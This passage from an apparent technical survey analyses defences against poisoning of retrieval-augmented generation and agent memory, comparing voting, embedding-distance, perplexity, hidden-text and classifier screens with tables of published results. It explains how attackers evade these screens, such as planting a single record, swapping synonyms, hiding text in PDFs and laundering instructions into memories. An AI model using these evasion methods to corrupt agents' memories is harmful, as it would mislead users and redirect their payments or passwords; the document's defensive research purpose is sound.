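|---|---|---|---|
| Query detection | 7.6 | 5.5 | 75.2 |
| Divide-and-Vote | 55.1 | 20.4 | 59.2 |
| RobustRAG | 52.9 | 50.5 | 53.1 |
| Isolation Forest | 61.6 | 53.2 | 76.1 |
| Language-model filter | 60.0 | 71.0 | 71.2 |
| Reranking | 61.7 | 80.5 | 61.8 |
| TrustRAG | 8.2 | 30.0 | 29.1 |

CamoDocs did best on HotpotQA, where it succeeded 60.8% of the time on average across the seven defences, compared with 43.9% for PoisonedRAG. On Natural Questions and MS-MARCO it averaged 31.6% and 24.7%, while PoisonedRAG averaged 41.9% and 42.9%. The passages CamoDocs altered read badly in places, even after a step meant to keep them fluent.

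There is a mathematical reason why spreading documents out has a cost. For any set of documents, Jung and colleagues show that

average squared distance to the question = spread + squared distance from the centre to the question

where the spread is the documents' average squared distance from their own centre. It can therefore never exceed the average squared distance to the question. To spread the documents widely, the attacker has to move some of them away from the question, which makes the search less likely to return them. With one document the spread is zero, and the attacker can place it as close to the question as he likes.

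Against TrustRAG, one CorruptRAG document per question succeeded about as often as ten CamoDocs documents (30.0% versus 29.1%). When Jung and colleagues planted ten CorruptRAG documents per question, the success rate fell to 8.3% because the extra copies formed a cluster. The CamoDocs rate also fell, to 19.0%, when they planted 25 documents. So an attacker who knows that a cluster filter is in place has a good reason to plant just one document.

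Query detection did stop the single document, which contained the user's question. But this defence requires the question, which nobody has asked before the commit, so a write-time screen would have to rely on a guess. TrustRAG and GuardRAG also start from a question.

### Letting documents vote

Voting is the best counterexample to the claim that group methods fail against a single document, because it works best when poison is rare. RobustRAG, introduced in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024), uses an isolate-then-aggregate procedure. It divides the retrieved passages into groups, and the model answers the question from each group separately. A poisoned passage can therefore corrupt only the answer from its own group.

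The system then combines the answers in one of two ways. It can extract keywords from each answer, keep the frequent ones and have the model use them to write a final answer. Or it can build the final answer word by word, combining the groups' predictions of each next word. Both methods are meant to limit the influence of a malicious answer enough for researchers to prove how the system performs in the worst case.

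In tests by Zhou and colleagues, PoisonedRAG succeeded against RobustRAG 83% of the time at a poison rate of 100% and 27% of the time at a rate of 20%. RobustRAG was the best of the five defences that Zhurekbay and colleagues tested against a single poisoned document. With Llama-3.1-8B as the model, the simpler Divide-and-Vote held the success rate of a single CorruptRAG document to between 13% and 20% on the three datasets. Voting clearly gives some protection against one poisoned document when the questions are about public facts.

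RobustRAG also lowers accuracy when there is no attack. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, it reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on Natural Questions from 71% to 61%. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 76% to 45%, well below the 76% it scored with no documents at all. One likely cause is that passages that make sense together may be of little use separately.

A-MemGuard applies a similar idea to agent memory. According to *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026), it retrieves several memories and has the model produce a line of reasoning from each. It scores how far each line departs from the consensus, filters out the memories behind those that diverge, and stores the failures as lessons for later decisions. Lin and colleagues class A-MemGuard as a defence at retrieval, so it can stop a poisoned record from influencing an answer but doesn't keep the record out of memory.

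Comparing lines of reasoning could reveal a bad procedure as well as a false fact, but it requires more than one record. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on memory formation, uses an adapted version of A-MemGuard that skips validation when it receives only one record, because consensus is then undefined. The researchers note that skipping validation does not mean treating the record as safe, but the record still goes through unchecked.

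The opposite failure occurs when the attacker's own entries form the consensus. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) reports that A-MemGuard works against attacks that plant few records, such as MemoryGraft, but fails against FARMA, which floods memory with forged entries that agree with each other until the true ones look like the exception. The paper also proposes a rival defence, so an independent test would be useful, but one would expect any vote to fail this way.

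### How many honest records a vote needs

Suppose an agent retrieves five records about its company's emergency travel provider. Four come from independent sources, such as the staff handbook and a past booking, and name the real firm. The fifth is poisoned and names ABC Travel Support. If each record has one vote, the real firm wins four to one.

This result depends on all four harmless records containing the answer. Zhou and colleagues cite an estimate that about 70% of retrieved documents don't directly contain the true answer. Suppose each harmless record independently has a 30% chance of naming the real firm and otherwise contributes no vote. The real firm then gets at least two votes and wins 35% of the time, gets one vote and ties with the poisoned record's answer 41% of the time, and gets no votes and loses 24% of the time. Real documents are not independent in this way, but the example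 shows how one poisoned record can still outvote four harmless ones.

Suppose the user told the agent once, months ago, which address should receive his invoices, and an attacker plants a record with a different address. The vote is tied, or if the agent never stored the real address, the attacker's record is the only vote. Breaking ties in favour of the newer record helps the attacker, while favouring the older one prevents the user from changing his address. Much of an agent's memory consists of facts like this, which a user has no reason to repeat. Even when he does repeat them, a memory system that merges repeated facts to save space removes the extra votes.

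Voting can also reject a true record when outdated records outnumber it. If four old records list a user's seat preference as aisle and a new one lists it as window, he may have changed his mind, but the new record would lose four to one, just as the attacker's travel firm did. To tell the two cases apart, the system would need to know who supplied the new record.

In a simple vote, the right answer wins only if

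h > p

where h is the number of independent honest records that answer the question correctly and p is the number of poisoned records that agree on the wrong answer. Beating one poisoned record therefore takes at least two honest ones. Jung and colleagues describe RobustRAG as assuming that fewer than half of the retrieved documents are malicious. One poisoned document in five easily meets that condition, but the vote can still fail if the other four don't answer the question.

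The honest records must also have separate origins. Two memories extracted from the same web page share a single source, so if the page is wrong, both are wrong. Agents can also multiply votes by accident. In Yang and colleagues' tests of A-MEM, poisoned text spread into other entries after the original write, so an attacker who planted one record could end up with several votes.

A write-time screen can run the same kind of vote by comparing a candidate record with those already in memory. This requires the same redundancy, which is least likely to exist when the agent learns something new. A screen that held back every uncorroborated record would hold back most first mentions, including those of the user's real preferences.

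### Where counting still helps

Counting can still catch attackers who need to write many records. FARMA depends on flooding the memory, so an operator could notice a sudden rise in writes or in new records that agree on an unusual point. The attacker could spread the writes over several weeks, so the operator should also count over longer periods.

The number of records from each source document is probably more useful than the daily total. MemoryGraft plants few records, but they all come from one file, so a strict limit on records per file could stop some of them before they are committed. The limit would also have to cover records that program code writes directly to the store. Spreading embeddings apart, as in CamoDocs, would not get around such a limit, because it does not change the number of records from the file. An attacker could get around the limit by using several websites or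 by putting everything needed into one record.

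## Detection by embedding distance and perplexity

A screen can compare documents with a *reference set* of records that the defender believes to be harmless, rather than with each other. It gives each record a score, which might measure where the record's embedding lies or how predictable its wording is, and compares that score with those of the reference set. This can catch a single crafted record, but only if crafting it changed what the score measures.

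### Too far from memory, or too close to a question

Embedding tests use one of two opposite rules. An *outlier rule* flags a record that lies far from the records already in memory. A *closeness rule* flags a record that lies suspiciously close to questions the user is likely to ask.

An outlier rule can find text unrelated to the agent's work, but it will miss a false record on a familiar subject. A sentence about the emergency booking provider will have an embedding close to those of other records on company travel, even if it names the wrong firm. A true record on a new subject, such as the first mention of a user's allergy, will look more unusual than that false one.

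*MEMSAD* (Gowda, 2026) compares two outlier rules with two closeness rules on the AgentPoison, MINJA and InjecMEM attacks. One outlier rule measures a record's distance to its ten nearest neighbours in the reference set. The other uses Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a record is from the centre of the reference set and gives more weight to directions in which the reference records vary little. The closeness rules are Gowda's own detector, also called MEMSAD, and the energy score, which combines a record's similarities to past questions and gives the highest ones the most weight.

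The table gives each method's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious record gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Method | AgentPoison | MINJA | InjecMEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance (outlier) | 0.420 | 0.694 | 0.452 |
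| Ten nearest neighbours (outlier) | 0.533 | 0.786 | 0.534 |
| Energy score (closeness) | 0.945 | 0.969 | 0.698 |
| MEMSAD (closeness) | 1.000 | 0.914 | 0.816 |

The AgentPoison column favours the closeness rules, because the past questions contained the attacker's trigger phrase. The outlier rules did badly on all three attacks. Mahalanobis distance scored below 0.5 on two of them, so the malicious records tended to look more normal than the harmless ones. At its working threshold, it flagged every malicious record but also 96.4% of the harmless ones.

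Gowda attributes this failure to the variety of subjects in an agent's memory, but the reference set may also have been too small. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, had that problem with DRS, an outlier test that looks for shifts in directions where harmless texts barely vary. When they first fitted it on 199 passages, fewer than the 384 numbers in each embedding, it flagged 94.5% of the harmless passages in a medical collection. Gowda calibrated MEMSAD on 50 records with embeddings of the same size. If the Mahalanobis test used the same 50, it probably had the same problem. With a larger reference set, DRS flagged only 3.5% of the harmless medical passages but missed 70% of the poisoned ones.

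One rule in RAGuard, a filter presented in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025), removes retrieved passages that are unusually similar to the user's question. The cutoff is the 97.5th percentile of similarity in a reference sample, which the paper describes as 1,000 random texts from the collection. With that sample, the rule would remove every retrieved passage, because the search has already picked the 15 closest of up to 8.8 million texts. The reported false positive rates of 2–10% suggest that the actual comparison was different. When Kumar and Sahaym rebuilt RAGuard, they set its thresholds from harmless passages that a search had returned, which is a fairer comparison.

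Kumar and Sahaym also found that RAGuard relied heavily on the target question, which PoisonedRAG's released program puts in front of every planted passage. On Natural Questions, RAGuard missed 19.1% of these passages and wrongly flagged 6.5% of harmless ones. When the researchers deleted the copied question and changed nothing else, RAGuard missed 76.3% of the planted passages, although the search still returned 93% of them for their target questions. The retrieval rate would be lower in a collection much larger than the 24,295 texts they used, but deleting the question clearly hurt detection more than retrieval.

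A closeness rule can also screen out useful memories. Records are stored to answer later questions, so a good record should be close to those questions. A staff handbook that prints common questions as headings above the answers would produce records much like PoisonedRAG's.

### How MEMSAD scores a record

MEMSAD runs before the commit, so it uses the user's past questions in place of the one the attacker has in mind. It keeps a rolling list of them, drops the oldest as new ones arrive, and computes the cosine similarity between each question and the candidate record. The score is the average of the highest similarity and the mean similarity:

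score(c) = ½ × max cos(c, q) + ½ × mean cos(c, q)

Here c is the embedding of the candidate record, and q runs over the embeddings of the past questions. The maximum should catch a record aimed at one question, and the mean should catch a record written to match many. MEMSAD computes the same score for each record in the reference set, takes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of those scores, and rejects the candidate if

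score(c) > μ + κσ

The defender chooses κ, and Gowda uses 2 in the main tests. The check takes about a millisecond per record.

Suppose the reference scores have a mean of 0.35 and a standard deviation of 0.05, so the threshold at κ = 2 is 0.45. The user has asked four questions, one of them about how much the company pays for a hotel room. Three candidate records arrive. One correctly gives the limit as 150 euros, one falsely gives it as 450 euros, and one is an attack text that copies the question to make sure the search finds it. All the similarities are invented:

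| Record | Similarity to each question | Maximum | Mean | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True limit | 0.62, 0.20, 0.15, 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.445 |
| False limit | 0.61, 0.20, 0.15, 0.12 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.440 |
| Copied question | 0.86, 0.22, 0.16, 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.34 | 0.600 |

MEMSAD rejects the copied question and accepts both the true and the false statement of the limit. Lowering κ doesn't help. At κ = 1.8, the threshold is 0.44, so MEMSAD would reject the true record and accept the false one. At κ = 1.7, it would reject both. Changing one number barely moves the embedding, and the direction of the move doesn't depend on whether the number is correct.

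### The link between hiding and being retrieved

Gowda's main theoretical claim is that an attacker who tries to hide from MEMSAD also hides from the search. Let v be the embedding of the past question closest to the record, with v and c both scaled to length 1. Their similarity is then R(c) = c · v. Its gradient, the direction in which it rises fastest as c moves, is

∇R(c) = v − (c · v)c

Now suppose that a detector's score is D = g(R), where g is any smooth function that rises with R. By the chain rule,

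∇D = g′(R) ∇R, with g′(R) > 0

According to the *gradient coupling theorem*, the gradients of the detector's score, D, and of the similarity that makes the search return the record, R, point the same way, so any small movement that lowers D also lowers R. If MEMSAD used only the maximum similarity, D and R would be the same quantity. The theorem also covers the converse case, in which a detector's score sometimes falls as R rises, so an attacker could sometimes gain similarity while looking less suspicious.

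The theorem's trade-off matters only to an attacker whose record is above the threshold. The false hotel limit is already below the threshold and close enough to the question for a search to find, so its author faces no trade-off. The argument also assumes that the victim's future question resembles one in the list.

The coupling is weaker for the combined score that MEMSAD uses. Gowda claims that, as long as the gradient of the mean doesn't oppose that of the maximum too strongly, any small change that lowers the combined score also lowers the maximum. But the proof shows only that the two gradients point broadly the same way, and the conclusion requires them to be parallel. For example, an attacker could make the false hotel record more narrowly about hotels, so that its similarities become 0.64, 0.08, 0.04 and 0.04. Its similarity to the hotel question rises from 0.61 to 0.64, but its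 mean falls to 0.20 and its combined score falls from 0.44 to 0.42.

The paper also gives a *certified radius*, a condition under which MEMSAD is supposed to be certain to catch a record:

s(attack) − s(benign) > κσ + η

The first term is the malicious record's similarity to the target question, and the second is the highest similarity that any reference record has to that question. The allowance η covers error in setting the threshold. Gowda puts it at no more than 0.044 for 50 reference records, so in the example the gap between the two terms must exceed 0.144. If the true hotel record is in the reference set, the guarantee covers the copied question, which has a gap of 0.24, but not the false limit, which has a gap of −0.01.

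The guarantee assumes that the target question is in the list of past questions and that the record's similarity to it is not unusually low compared with the other questions. Gowda notes that a colluding user who plants misleading questions can break this. Under the combined score, some records also have a large enough gap but still score below the threshold. Suppose there are 20 past questions, and a record has a similarity of 0.80 to the hotel question and zero to the rest. Its gap of 0.18 is large enough, but its mean is 0.04 and its score is 0.42, below the threshold of 0.45. A stricter condition in the paper's appendix accounts for a low mean, and this record would not meet it.

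A larger reference set can place the threshold more accurately, but it can't separate scores that overlap. Gowda models harmless and malicious scores as normal distributions of equal width with centres ρ standard deviations apart. If the two kinds of record are equally common, the best threshold misclassifies a fraction Φ(−ρ/2) of them, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Gowda estimates ρ at 1.93 for MINJA and 1.27 for InjecMEM, which gives error rates of about 17% and 26%.

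### What the experiments found

Gowda tested MEMSAD on a memory of 1,000 synthetic records covering reminders, calendar events, user preferences, facts, document references, configuration settings and past conversations. AgentPoison used 5 malicious records, MINJA used 10 and InjecMEM used 15.

The experiments included three other defences. The *watermark* defence adds a hidden statistical pattern to the wording of every legitimate record and rejects any record without it. *Pattern rules* check for suspicious phrases, and the *probe test* measures a record's average similarity to 16 prepared questions. The combined defence rejects a record if the watermark, the probe test or MEMSAD flags it.

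| Defence | AgentPoison flagged (%) | MINJA flagged (%) | InjecMEM flagged (%) | Harmless flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Pattern rules | 60 | 40 | 80 | 10 |
| Probe test | 100 | 7 | 60 | 1 |
| MEMSAD | 0 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Combined | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The paper's "combined defence" achieved its headline result, a recall of 1.00 with no false positives. The watermark alone achieves the same result, so it is little evidence of how well MEMSAD works. MEMSAD caught 4 of the 10 MINJA records and 3 of the 15 InjecMEM records. Its recall on AgentPoison rose from 0 to 100% when the past questions contained the trigger phrase, but a defender who doesn't know the phrase would have no such questions.

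The combined figures are also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. The appendix attributes the perfect result on MINJA to MEMSAD, on the grounds that MINJA's records get around the watermark. If they do, the other two parts of the defence could catch at most 47% of them. A defence that rejects everything the probe test flags must also have a false positive rate of at least 1%, because the probe test flagged 1% of harmless records. The watermark is also a poor fit for an agent that writes a poisoned record itself after reading a web page, because the system would probably mark that record as legitimate.

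MEMSAD's false positive rate of zero comes from 20 trials with 1,000 harmless records each, all from the same synthetic source. In a separate test, MEMSAD flagged 9.0% of harmless records in the AgentPoison setting and 13.8% in the MINJA setting when the past questions used to set its threshold covered the same subjects as the real ones. It flagged 37% when only half the questions matched, and more than 95% when they were random or came from another field. Unrelated questions have low similarity to the reference records, so they produce a low threshold, which ordinary records exceed once relevant questions arrive. This could happen when an agent gets a new user or its user changes jobs.

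The results also depend on the program that computes the embeddings and on the choice of κ. Across six such programs, MEMSAD's recall on InjecMEM ranged from 0 to 100%, and with one of the better ones it flagged about 9–14% of harmless records. In a smaller memory of 200 records, MEMSAD caught 80% of the InjecMEM records and flagged 10% of harmless ones at κ = 1, while at κ = 2 it caught 40% and flagged no harmless ones. At κ = 3, it caught no InjecMEM records.

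Gowda did not test MEMSAD on plain false statements. The malicious records used openly command-like wording, which made them so easy to detect that GPT-4o-mini, asked to judge each text, identified every one without flagging any harmless records. MEMSAD might still catch a false statement that repeats a likely question, but MEMSAD's score would not distinguish an ordinary false sentence from the true one it replaces.

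### Swapping words for synonyms

The coupling theorem assumes that an attacker moves the embedding smoothly, but real attackers change words. Gowda simulated an attacker who knew MEMSAD's threshold and replaced words with synonyms to lower the score, while keeping the record among the five that the search returned. With four or five replacements per record, 100% of AgentPoison and InjecMEM records and 80% of MINJA records evaded detection, and the search returned them as often as before.

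Gowda explains this with a bound. If each replacement moves the embedding by at most ε, then r replacements change both the similarity to a question and MEMSAD's score by at most rε. With ε at about 0.004, five replacements change either number by at most 0.02. The replacements can therefore only hide records that scored just above the threshold. A drop of 0.02 can take such a record below the threshold and still leave it among the five closest to the question.

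It is unclear how often the trick works, because another table in the paper has conflicting results. In that table, MEMSAD still caught 100% of AgentPoison records and 80% of MINJA records after the replacements. The AgentPoison results may conflict because the past questions contained the trigger phrase in only one of the tables, and MEMSAD misses those records anyway without it. This would not explain the conflicting MINJA results.

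An extended version, MEMSAD+, also compares the short letter sequences in a record with those in harmless records. Substituting synonyms changes these sequences even when it barely changes the embedding. The added comparison raised recall from 0% to 40% on altered InjecMEM records and from 20% to 60% on the originals.

The memory system may also reword the record. When Gowda ran the attacks through Mem0, the search returned no AgentPoison or MINJA records, but the retrieval rate for InjecMEM fell only from 7% to 5%. Rewording can therefore disable an attack that depends on exact wording, though a harmful claim may remain.

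### The length of an embedding and the predictability of a text

Some searches rank records by the dot product q · m instead of cosine similarity. The dot product depends on the embedding's *norm* (its length) as well as its direction. For example, records at (3, 4) and (6, 8) have norms of 5 and 10. Both have a cosine similarity of 0.96 to a question at (4, 3), but their dot products with it are 24 and 48. An attacker can therefore raise a record's ranking by finding words that make its embedding longer. A norm test checks for unusually long embeddings. Kumar and Sahaym point out that the test is useless in systems that scale every embedding to length 1, because all records then have the same norm.

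Perplexity doesn't depend on embeddings or on a question, so a screen can compute it before the commit. For a text of n words,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(wᵢ | earlier words))

where p is the probability that the model gives to each word after reading the ones before it. If every word has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Attackers who choose words only for their effect on the search tend to produce text with high perplexity.

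Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tried both kinds of filter on Natural Questions, with GPT-4o-mini answering the questions. These are the attack success rates:

| Attack | No defence (%) | Perplexity filter (%) | Norm filter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 62 | 60 | 61 |
| PoisonedRAG, search system known | 64 | 63 | 64 |
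| Direct injection | 94 | 94 | 94 |
| CorruptRAG, fixed wording | 89 | 90 | 90 |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 88 | 89 | 89 |
| AgentPoison | 99 | 100 | 100 |

Neither the embedding filter nor the perplexity filter made a noticeable difference. The search used cosine similarity, which ignores an embedding's length, so an attacker had no reason to produce the unusually long embeddings that a length filter would catch. Most of these attacks also use ordinary sentences, which a perplexity filter is unlikely to flag.

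A perplexity score can miss a short strange passage because it averages over the whole text. Suppose a document has 90 ordinary words with a probability of 1/20 each and 10 strange ones with a probability of 1/1,000 each. The strange words alone would have a perplexity of 1,000, but the whole document has a perplexity of about 30, not far above the 20 of a normal text. RAGuard therefore splits each text in two. If the strange words are all in the second half, the halves have perplexities of 20 and about 44. RAGuard flags a text if the difference between its halves is unusual or if either half has unusually high perplexity.

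In tests by Cheng and colleagues on Natural Questions, a perplexity filter on whole texts missed 40.7% of PoisonedRAG's texts and wrongly flagged 69.7% of harmless ones. The full RAGuard filter missed 3.8% and wrongly flagged 2.8%. Kumar and Sahaym got far worse results when they rebuilt RAGuard. One reason may be that Cheng and colleagues focused on attackers who know the search system and adjust individual words to suit it, which makes their text less natural.

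Perplexity tests are also harder to use on agent memory because the agent's own model often writes the candidate record, which will usually have low perplexity even if the source web page did not. Harmless records can have high perplexity because they contain booking codes, street addresses and unusual names, which are hard to predict. A model that has never seen the company's hotel policy is unlikely to assign a much lower probability to 450 euros than to 150.

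### Good ranking without a usable threshold

AUROC measures how well a detector ranks malicious texts above harmless ones, but a screen has to accept or reject each record at a fixed threshold. Kumar and Sahaym show that AUROC and performance at a fixed threshold can differ widely. They set a perplexity threshold at the 99th percentile of harmless passages and tested it against PoisonedRAG in four collections. They used the passages that PoisonedRAG's creators released for Natural Questions and generated new ones with the published method for the other three.

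| Collection | Missed (%) | Harmless flagged (%) | Missed if 5% of harmless flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 100 | 0.5 | 80.9 |
| Medical | 6.2 | 0.0 | 4.6 |
| Financial | 100 | 0.5 | 100 |
| Legal | 55.1 | 0.0 | 39.2 |

On Natural Questions, the threshold missed every poisoned passage, although the AUROC was 0.773. To see how this can happen, suppose that 77 of 100 harmless passages have a perplexity of 20, the other 23 have a perplexity of 60, and every poisoned passage has a perplexity of 40. A poisoned passage scores higher than a harmless one 77% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.77. But any threshold that catches the poisoned passages also flags 23% of the harmless ones. If the defender will accept flagging only 1% of harmless passages, the threshold has to be at least 60, which is too high to catch any poisoned passages.

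Perplexity achieved an AUROC of 0.993 on the regenerated medical passages but failed completely on PoisonedRAG's original text. Because it worked mainly on those particular regenerated passages, a researcher who had tested only them would have wrongly concluded that perplexity works in general.

The gap can be larger still when a detector has learned an accidental feature of its test data. Kumar and Sahaym trained their own detector to estimate the probability that a passage is malicious, and it flagged passages at 0.5 or above. On the medical collection, it caught every poisoned passage without a false alarm. The poisoned passages there were much shorter than the harmless ones, so the researchers lengthened them with shuffled words from harmless text. The AUROC fell only to 0.953 because most poisoned passages still scored higher than harmless ones, but the detector now missed 98.6% of them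 because they scored below 0.5.

A new threshold can partly fix this. If the defender accepts a false positive rate of 5%, the same detector misses 32.1% of malicious passages. The defender can set that threshold using only harmless passages. But among 10,000 records of which 10 are malicious, the detector would flag about 500 harmless records to catch about 7 malicious ones. When Kumar and Sahaym also removed the copied question from the medical passages, the AUROC fell to 0.503, which is close to chance, so no threshold could help.

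These tests covered only 40 questions per collection, and all the filters ran after a user had asked a question. The problem with thresholds should still apply before a document enters memory, because a write-time screen also has to turn a score into a decision. Published results often make it hard to judge how well a detector would do this. Kumar and Sahaym surveyed 21 evaluations of defences against poisoned documents and found that 12 did not report the false positive rate at the threshold the defence used. At least 8 used poisoned passages that contained the target question word for word, so their detectors may have been detecting the copied question.

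## Reading a record for instructions and hidden rules

A sentence that would make an agent send a user's invoices to a new address can have ordinary wording and an ordinary embedding, so a semantic screen has to include specific questions about what the sentence would make the agent do. Several of these questions are easier to answer from the source document than from the record, because the agent often drops the most revealing parts when it writes the record.

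### Text that a person cannot see

A screen should first check whether the agent received text that a human reader would not see. *PhantomLint* (2025) lists many ways to hide text in web pages and PDFs. An attacker can match the text's colour to the background, make it transparent, cover it with an image or place it far outside the visible page. *PhantomLint* argues that attackers have too many options for a detector to depend on recognising any one of them.

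Even the visible words in a PDF may differ from the ones the agent receives. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) explains that a viewer draws each letter from a shape in the font, while a program that extracts text looks up the letter's code in a separate table. Whoever makes the file can put anything in that table. A page with no hidden paragraph could therefore display one bank account number and give the agent another.

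A more general check is to turn the page into an image, read it with character-recognition software, and compare the result with the extracted text. This should expose most hidden text, however the attacker hid it. But character recognition makes mistakes, so the screen would have to tolerate small differences and could miss a changed digit in an account number.

Hidden text is too common to treat as proof of an attack. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) reports hidden text in about 3.4% of 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments. Nearly all of it was in HTML comments, which GitHub doesn't display but an agent receives in the raw text. A screen therefore has to read this text and evaluate any instructions in it, instead of rejecting every item with hidden text.

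The researchers also looked for invisible characters in project description files. Some have no width and can sit inside a word, where they may stop a fixed rule from matching it. A summariser often leaves these characters out when it rewrites the text, and a screen that checks only the record would then miss them.

### Commands and standing rules

The screen should then check whether the text states a fact or gives the agent an instruction. An instruction in the source can become a factual claim in the record. For example, if a web page contains an instruction to remember that the user prefers a certain bank, the record may say only that the user prefers that bank. *SAFE-Mem* (2026) calls this a laundered memory and points out that it contains no instruction, so training a model to ignore instructions from outsiders doesn't help. According to *ClawMMU* (2026), a poisoned entry that has passed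 through several summaries reads like the agent's own notes.

Recipes, installation guides and expense policies all contain commands, so a command in the source isn't necessarily suspicious. It is more useful to ask who the command is for and how long it is supposed to apply. Instructions for an AI assistant to follow in all future conversations are much harder to explain innocently than instructions for a reader setting up a program.

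Some commands take effect only under a condition. In one attack from MPBench, a benchmark by Dash and colleagues, a document contains an instruction to save something once the user gives an ordinary reply such as "yes". The resulting record may state only that the user has a 90-day exemption from a second login step. From the record alone, it looks as though the user agreed to the exemption. The source shows that the exemption came from a stranger's document, and that the reply that triggered the save was one the user gave for another reason.

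Other conditions are part of the rule itself, as in a rule to recommend a certain firm whenever a flight is cancelled. These are more likely to survive in the record, because the rule doesn't work without them. A screen can look for these conditions and assess what the agent would do when each is met.

Repetition is another clue that the agent may remove when it summarises. An attacker can make the same claim several times in different words so that the summariser treats it as important, and the summary may then contain the claim only once.

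### Authority, scope and destinations

Many attack texts describe a firm as official or a procedure as approved. The screen should identify who supposedly gave the approval and who is reporting it, which it can do at this stage even if it can't yet tell whether the approval is real. A web page may be the only source for its own claim to be official, but the record can keep the word "official" without naming the page.

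The screen should also check whether a rule covers more than its subject justifies. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) shows an email that is about one client's account but asks the agent to copy an outside address into outgoing messages to any recipient. A summariser can also widen a rule by accident. If a company says to use a certain travel firm during a strike, the record may leave out the strike. If the screen has both the source and the record, it can compare the people, tasks and period that each one covers.

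The most dangerous records change where payments, passwords or messages go, or where the agent gets its downloads. In one MPBench example, a document says that staff normally re-enter their passwords at a certain web address to stay connected to the network. The sentence contains no command or urgent language, but anyone who relies on it will give their password to the attacker. Another example is an invented account of a successful task in which an agent downloaded its settings from the attacker's address.

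A screen can recognise such a change just by checking whether acting on the record would involve a new destination, without deciding whether the author is malicious. Here too, the source may contain more than the record's text. The travel page in Faizan's example gives the false provider's web domain as the one to use for support. In his sample record, that domain appears only in the field that names the source, so a check that read only the record's text would miss it.

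### Fixed rules and trigger words

The simplest screens use fixed rules to look for particular words or patterns. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026), which tests ways to detect attacks in legal contracts, uses five patterns as a baseline and counts a passage as suspicious if any of them matches. The researchers took the patterns from public lists of known attack wording before scoring any documents, so they could not fit the rules to the test.

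Faizan proposes a scoring system instead. A new outside contact or vendor adds 30 points of risk, a change to a sensitive category such as payment instructions or emergency contacts adds 20, and a conflict with an existing memory adds 40. The record about ABC Travel Support would score 50 under the first two rules, or 90 if the memory already named another official provider. Two of these rules therefore depend on what the organisation or the agent already has on record, not just on the new record's wording.

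His sample program is cruder. It adds 25 points if the user hasn't confirmed the record and 25 for each list of words the record matches, then blocks any record that scores 50 or more. It would block an unconfirmed note that an airline's support desk closes at six because "support" is on one of the lists, though that word has little to do with why the false travel provider is dangerous.

Classifiers trained on examples of attacks and harmless text can develop the same weakness. Li and Liu (2024) built a test called NotInject to measure it in *InjecGuard*. They looked for words much more common in attacks than in ordinary text, then had GPT-4o-mini and three people with security expertise remove unsuitable ones. GPT-4o-mini wrote 339 harmless sentences containing these trigger words, and the researchers reviewed them by hand. A third of the sentences contain one trigger word, a third contain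 two and a third contain three.

Four open-source classifiers each wrongly flagged more than 40% of the sentences in NotInject, all of which are harmless. Li and Liu examined one classifier from the company ProtectAI and found that it gave most of its attention to the word "ignore" in a harmless question about a software warning. The same bias could stop an agent from remembering that its user ignores calls from recruiters.

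To reduce this bias, Li and Liu gave their own classifier every entry in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single word can't be an attack, so any word the classifier flagged had to be a source of bias. They generated 1,000 harmless examples containing those words and added them to the training data.

Newer detectors do better, but some still react to trigger words. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the detector Granite wrongly flagged 1.77% of NotInject sentences with one trigger word and 10.62% of those with three. Qwen3Guard's rate rose from 0% to 3.54%. LLaDA-Guard, the paper's own detector, flagged none of the 339 sentences. A detector that never flagged anything would score the same, so NotInject results are informative only alongside a test on real attacks.

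### Ten screens on the same texts

Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, reports both kinds of result for ten configurations. Three of them are versions of Aegis, an open-source memory system that he develops, so he was testing his own product. Aegis screens each proposed memory in four stages, and rejects or flags it if any stage finds a problem:

1. Input validation checks the length, structure and character encoding.
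2. A secrets detector looks for passwords, access keys, card numbers and personal data.
3. Fixed rules look for attempts to override instructions, change the model's role or send data out.
4. A language model classifies the text.

The benchmark uses five collections. One from the company deepset contains 263 direct injections, in which the attacker's command is the input itself. InjecAgent supplied 250 indirect injections, which reach the agent through a tool. The harmless texts are 750 ordinary requests from Dolly-15k, 750 artificial memory entries and the 339 sentences in NotInject. In the table, a "judge" is a general language model that decides whether a text is malicious.

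| Screen | Direct attacks caught (%) | Indirect attacks caught (%) | NotInject flagged (%) | Dolly flagged (%) | Memory entries flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Simple patterns | 14.4 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| ProtectAI DeBERTa v2 | 41.4 | 66.0 | 42.8 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| LLM Guard | 41.4 | 65.6 | 42.8 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 22.8 | 0 | 6.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini judge | 82.9 | 67.2 | 4.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
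| Claude Haiku 4.5 judge | 75.7 | 93.2 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Aegis, stages 1–3 | 14.4 | 62.0 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Aegis, all stages, GPT-4o-mini | 67.7 | 74.4 | 3.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Aegis, all stages, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.1 | 83.2 | 3.5 | 0.1 | 0 |

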